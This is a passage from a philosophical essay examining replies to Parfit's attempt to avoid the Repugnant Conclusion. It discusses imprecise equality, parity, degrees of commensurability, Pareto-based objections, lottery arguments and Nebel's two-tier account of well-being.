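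Fanciullo thinks the two worlds can't be imprecisely equal, even though ecstasy and drabness differ so much in quality, because imprecision requires a trade-off and here nobody gives anything up. A banker who also takes on some mildly rewarding writing has a better career than before, although banking and writing are very different. Scattering the ecstasy does change it, because half a second may be too short for some of what made the minute good. But Fanciullo could keep the minute whole and put the drab years after it, and the resulting lives would still be close to those in Drab Z. His argument is easier to resist at the earlier stage, where he compares A with lives of one minute.

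### Does each extra life add as much as the last?

In *Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Karsten Klint Jensen (2020) argues that a modified form of Parfit's view may be largely defensible if we give up the claim that the value of extra lives does not diminish, even though the view conflicts with Non-Elitism.

Suppose each extra poor life adds the same amount of value, and some number of excellent lives is better than any number of poor ones. The difference in value between the excellent lives and the poor ones must then be infinite, because no finite number of poor lives can make up for it. Jensen does not think Parfit's zones of imprecise equality can bridge an infinite difference. If he is right, there is still a sharp boundary between two kinds of life that are almost the same.

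If each extra poor life adds less value than the one before, the total value of these lives can approach a limit without reaching it. The excellent lives then need only be worth more than that limit to outweigh any number of poor lives, and zones of imprecise equality can make the change from one kind of life to the next less abrupt.

Jensen originally claimed to prove the stronger result that, if value does not diminish and some number of excellent lives is better than any number of poor ones, then a single excellent life is too. Jensen (2022) withdrew the proof in an erratum after Johan Jacobsson pointed out a mistake. The corrected version applies when each extra life adds the same amount of value. It does not apply if, for example, the thousandth excellent life adds infinitely more than each of the first 999. Jensen still maintains that zones of imprecise equality would fail in such a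 case, but he offers this as a suggestion, not a proof.

Thomas uses a gamble to argue that non-diminishing value and lexical superiority are incompatible. Suppose Z+ has ten times as many people as Z, all with lives barely worth living. We can either have Z+ for certain or take a gamble that gives us A if we win and Z if we lose. If the chance of winning is tiny, say one in a million, it seems better to have Z+. If it is better, the difference in value between A and Z must be less than a million times the difference between Z+ and Z. Now take a world with a trillion times as many people as Z+. If the value of extra lives does not diminish, the difference between this world and Z is more than a million times the difference between Z+ and Z, so this world is better than A.

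Parfit could insist that even one chance in a trillion trillion of getting A makes the gamble worth taking, but Thomas finds this hard to believe. Parfit could also refuse to say that one difference in value is a million times another. He holds that even the idea of an imprecise amount implies too much precision, and that we should speak only of differences. This refusal would block the argument but make it hard to explain what he means by non-diminishing value.

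Jensen avoids these difficulties by giving up a claim that Parfit wanted to keep. Anyone who adopts this proposal must explain why the value of extra good lives diminishes if the badness of extra miserable lives does not.

### The other ways out

Arrhenius credits James Goodrich with the point that even if (K) is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, it does not follow that we should accept (K). There are other ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and one of them might be less implausible than (K).

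For example, someone who believes in a critical level could reject an addition step in a later round, where the newcomers are below that level. This is hard to accept, because all the existing people gain. But if we accept (K), we must believe that in some round, no number of people's gains could outweigh a smaller loss to one person who is better off than they are. Parfit says that (H) could not be defensibly rejected, but he is discussing newcomers at 95, whose lives are almost as good as anyone's. He does not consider whether (K) is harder to accept than rejecting an addition step near the bottom.

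## Can a more exact account of incomparability rescue the escape?

Several philosophers accept Parfit's idea that some steps on the way to Z are not improvements, but think he chose the wrong relation to explain why, or left it too vague. Chang (2022), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts that imprecise equality can stop the sequence before Z. If it is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement to one of two imprecisely equal worlds should make it better than the other. We could then improve each world in the zone of imprecise equality until it was better than the one before, and the sequence would continue to Z. In the third argument, we would do this by adding more people before each equalising step.

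Parfit can reply that the name is misleading. His definition doesn't imply that a large enough improvement to one outcome must make it better than the other, and he already assumes in his answer to the Continuum Argument that no increase in numbers would do so. But this brings back the difficulty that (K) must hold however many people gain.

Chang also objects that lexical superiority cannot answer every argument of this kind. Suppose 1,000 people have upper-class lives. Each of fifty steps adds one person and makes everyone slightly worse off, until 1,050 people have lower-class lives. If every step is an improvement, the last world is better than the first, which seems false. Yet upper-class lives don't seem lexically better than lower-class ones, since a vast number of lower-class lives might well be better than 1,000 upper-class lives.

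This example is weaker than it looks. If the original lives are at level 100, total well-being can rise at every step only if the final lives are above about 95, which is hardly a drop from one class to another. If the final lives are worse than that, the total falls at some step, and we can deny that this step is an improvement without appealing to any special relation. The third argument doesn't have this weakness, because each round adds so many people.

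### Parity

Chang thinks that being on a par is a fourth basic way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Its main advantage, she argues, is that it fits the intuition that a large gain in numbers can make up for a slight loss of quality. If a baker runs out of vanilla and uses orange essence instead, the cake might be neither better nor worse than usual, nor exactly as good. Similarly, a population of 1,000 people at level 99 is worse than one of 1,000 at level 100, but a population of 1,500 at level 99 might be on a par with the one at level 100.

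To explain how parity arises, she compares values to the neighbourhoods of a city. Soho and the Upper West Side are good places to live in different ways, and an extra coffee bar in one would not make it better than the other. She suggests that a vast number of people living at subsistence might likewise be on a par with a smaller number who are somewhat better off. Adding more people at subsistence would not change this, because the world would remain in the same neighbourhood.

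This does little for (K), because B's advantage over Raised A Plus does not come from numbers. Chang allows that improvements in quality can still matter where extra numbers do not. The two worlds also don't seem to be in different neighbourhoods, since everyone in them is between levels 95 and 101. So in the early rounds, saying that the worlds are on a par only renames (K). Parity is more credible in a later round where people lose something important, but Parfit could appeal to the same loss.

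### Almost better

Parfit's account also leaves a puzzle about our intuitions. When we compare neighbouring worlds in the Continuum Argument, we nearly always judge the larger one to be better. If the two are only imprecisely equal, this judgement is a mistake, and it is unclear why we make it so consistently when we hesitate or disagree about Einstein and Bach.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, answer that incommensurability comes in degrees. They call two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Many preference rankings can be permissible, meaning that it would not be a mistake to have them, because there are many reasonable ways to weigh the quality of lives against their number. One world is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and almost better if it is higher in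 nearly all of them. We easily mistake "almost better" for "better", which explains why each step looks like an improvement.

"Better" is transitive on this account because each ranking is, but "almost better" is not, because the ranking that is the exception can be different at each step. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four populations, each larger than the last, whose members spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and a local army band respectively. On every permissible ranking, no number of people listening to muzak can make up for the loss of real music, but the rankings differ on where muzak begins. Each step crosses that line on only one ranking, so each population is almost better than the one before it, yet the last is worse than the first on every ranking.

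Each ranking therefore contains a sharp threshold. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that this is unavoidable if the rankings are complete and transitive and put Z below A. Parfit wanted zones instead of a sharp threshold, and on their account a zone consists of many sharp thresholds in different places.

### A consistent set of rankings

To apply this to the third argument, let RA be Raised A Plus, and let RB and RC be the worlds that benign additions to B and C produce. Equalising RA gives B, equalising RB gives C, and equalising RC gives D, the last world.

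One imprecise step would not be enough. Toby Handfield proved a general result of this kind in 2014, which Chang restates. Suppose that only the step from RA to B is imprecise and every other step is an improvement. Then D is better than B, because all the steps from B to D are improvements. RA is better than A, and A is better than D. By transitivity, RA is better than B, which contradicts the assumption that the step from RA to B is imprecise. Anyone who keeps all the addition steps and relies on imprecision must therefore find it in at least two equalising steps.

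If all three equalising steps are imprecise, the contradiction disappears. Hájek and Rabinowicz discuss only the Continuum Argument, but we can adapt their method to illustrate this with three permissible rankings.

| Ranking | Worlds, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | RA, A, D, RC, C, RB, B |
| 2 | RB, B, RA, A, D, RC, C |
| 3 | RC, C, RB, B, RA, A, D |

Every addition step is an improvement in all three rankings, since RA is above A, RB above B and RC above C. Each equalising step is an improvement in two of the three, with B above RA in rankings 2 and 3, C above RB in 1 and 3, and D above RC in 1 and 2. But support for moving away from A falls as the sequence goes on. B is above A in two rankings, C is above A in one, and D is below A in all three.

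The same pattern can be built with any number of rounds. This matters because two out of three rankings is not "nearly all", and three rounds are too few to get from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. With 99 rounds and 99 rankings, each equalising step would be an improvement in 98 of the rankings, and the last world would still be below A in all 99.

The "nearly all" requirement can be only so strict. If there are infinitely many permissible rankings, the exceptions might have zero total weight. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that if "almost better" requires this, it becomes transitive, and the last world then cannot be worse than A.

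The model shows that Parfit can consistently accept every addition step, treat every equalising step as imprecise and still hold that the last world is worse than A, but not that the three rankings are permissible. Anyone who holds ranking 1 must think that the slight losses in the first equalising step outweigh the far greater gains. Chang has a related worry about Rabinowicz's approach. If such one-sided weightings are permissible here, they should be permissible elsewhere, and many things that seem clearly better than others will turn out not to be.

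### Non-Elitism or Pareto

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that Hájek and Rabinowicz cannot plausibly answer an argument from benign addition. If Hájek and Rabinowicz say that an equalising step is only almost better, they must reject Non-Elitism and hold that, however many of the worst off gain, their gains would only almost make up for a slight loss to one of the best off.

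The account makes it easier to say which of the one-person exchanges fails. Different rankings can reject different exchanges, so each exchange is almost better and none stands out. But each dissenting ranking must still reject some exchange, however many people gain from it. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find such a ranking too implausible to count as a permissible view.

The alternative is to say that an addition step is only almost better, because it creates inequality. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that this threatens a weak form of the Pareto principle. Under this form, one world is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.

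| World | People and levels |
|---|---|
| Small | n at 10 |
| Equal | 2n at 11 |
| Unequal | n at 12; n at 50 |

Going from Small to Unequal is a benign addition. Suppose Unequal's inequality keeps it from being better than Small. Equal seems at least as good as Small, since it has more people, everyone is better off and there is still no inequality. If Unequal were better than Equal, it would also be better than Small. So we must deny that Unequal is better than Equal, although everyone in Unequal is at 12 or 50 and everyone in Equal is at 11.

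This is a strong objection to someone who dislikes every form of inequality. But the added people are better off than the others in this example and worse off in Raised A Plus. One could object to adding people below the level of those in A without objecting to adding people above it. To run the same argument against Raised A Plus, we would need an equal world of the same size, with everyone below 95, that is at least as good as A. Anyone who accepts Parfit's answer to the Continuum Argument will deny that such a world exists.

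Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider a similar reply, that A might be preferable because everyone in it has a fantastic life. They find it odd to allow this reason for preferring A while ruling out a concern for equality, which many more people share. They also say that a reply should not block the argument by itself, as an appeal to average well-being would, because incommensurability would then be unnecessary.

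Their presentation assumes that the average is higher after the addition step than it was in A. This can't be true if the sequence is to descend, because the equalising step raises the average again, and everyone in B would then be better off than people were in A. In Parfit's version, the addition step lowers the average. The argument does not need the assumption, because the principle that benign additions are improvements does not involve averages.

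Even giving up the addition step may not be enough. Suppose we make the people in A much better off and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If this world is almost better than A, and equalising it produces an even better world, a version of Z, then Z is above A in nearly every ranking, which makes it almost better than A. But Parfit, like Hájek and Rabinowicz, wants to say that Z is worse than A.

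### Choosing what is almost better

Arrhenius and Stefánsson ask what we should do when one option is almost better than another. If an option is better on every permissible ranking but one, it seems plausible that we ought to choose it. But this rule would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about what to choose, because someone who followed it through a long enough version of the sequence would move from A, one choice at a time, to a world that is worse than A on every permissible ranking.

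A defender could say that we are never required to take a step that some permissible ranking opposes. If all the worlds in the model were available at once, we could also rule out D, since no ranking puts it first, while RA, RB and RC each come first in one ranking. But if near agreement among the rankings never creates a requirement, it is unclear how one world's being almost better than another should affect our choice.

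### A lottery over two planets

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use choices under risk to argue against incomparability in general. They rely on two principles. Negative Dominance implies that one lottery is not better than another if no outcome of the first is at least as good as any outcome of the second. Personal Good implies that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, provided each person is equally likely to exist in both.

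We can apply their argument to (K) by imagining two planets, each with as many people as Raised A Plus. A fair coin toss determines what happens on them.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First planet like Raised A Plus, second like B | First planet like B, second like Raised A Plus |
| 2 | Both like Raised A Plus, but one person on the first is slightly better off | Both like B |

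Suppose (K) is true of each planet whatever happens on the other. Each outcome of Lottery 2 is then incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 1, because a slight benefit to one person does not make them comparable. So by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better. But one person has better prospects in Lottery 2, and everyone else has the same prospects in both lotteries. So by Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

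Someone who cares only about the level of the very best lives could deny that (K) applies to each planet separately, since equalising one planet does not lower that level while people on the other are still at 101. Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply for defenders of incomparability is a more general one, which is to weaken Negative Dominance. They suggest requiring only that, on each admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery ranks above some outcome of the other. Lottery 2 meets this requirement because its heads outcome ranks above both outcomes of Lottery 1 if Raised A Plus is ranked above B, and its tails outcome does if B is ranked higher.

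This reply suits Hájek and Rabinowicz, who already explain incommensurability as disagreement between complete rankings. It is less clear that Chang can use it, since she treats parity as a basic relation. Tarsney and colleagues also point out that Negative Dominance and Personal Good conflict in some infinite cases even when all outcomes are comparable, which gives everyone some reason to doubt that both principles always hold.

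### Two kinds of well-being

Nebel proposes a different source of incommensurability. He thinks the world with the greatest total well-being is best, but that well-being has important and trivial parts, which no single numerical scale can measure. In his simplified model, lives barely worth living contain only trivial goods, and excellent lives also contain important ones. On this view, no number of lives barely worth living contains as much well-being as a large population of excellent lives.

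This lets him keep the principle behind (I), that a greater and more equal sum of well-being is better, while denying that every equalising step produces a greater sum. If the original people have important goods and the newcomers have only trivial ones, giving everyone a life with only trivial goods would reduce the total, however many people gained.

If any gain in important goods outweighed any loss of trivial ones, a single excellent life would be better than any number of poor lives. Nebel finds this absurd, so he adds thresholds. Suppose a gain of more than 5 important units outweighs any trivial loss, and a smaller gain outweighs a loss of fewer than 20 trivial units per important unit gained. A world with 2 more important units and 30 fewer trivial units than another is then better. If it instead had 1,000 fewer trivial units, the two worlds would be on a par.

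Here parity comes from a conflict between kinds of good, as it does when we compare careers. A difference in population size alone cannot produce it. But this gives (K) little support. If the majority gain important goods too, such as deeper friendships, the total rises and B is better. If the original people lose important goods and the others gain only trivial ones, the combined loss to a large group will probably pass the threshold, and the more equal world will be worse. The view therefore blocks the third argument much as Parfit blocked the Up Down Argument: it implies that some equalising step makes things worse.

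The proposal has a drawback even with the thresholds. Nebel shows that, on this view, no number of poor lives could be better than a single excellent life, although they need not be worse. He makes this easier to accept by suggesting that the best things in life, such as love and shared projects, require other people, so a life lived alone might not be excellent.

Another difficulty arises if important goods can come in tiny amounts. If virtue is such a good, a vast number of slightly virtuous people could have more virtue in total than billions of highly virtuous people. Nebel suggests that the most important goods might be all-or-nothing, such as being free or having a meaningful life, or that great virtue might be lexically better than slight virtue.

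These replies are harder to use against Roller-Coaster Z. Nebel counts great evils as important, so they can cancel out the best things in life and leave only a trivial surplus. But suffering can increase very gradually, as in Venkatesh's painkiller example. If each life keeps a tiny surplus of important good, enough of these lives will together contain more important good than A.
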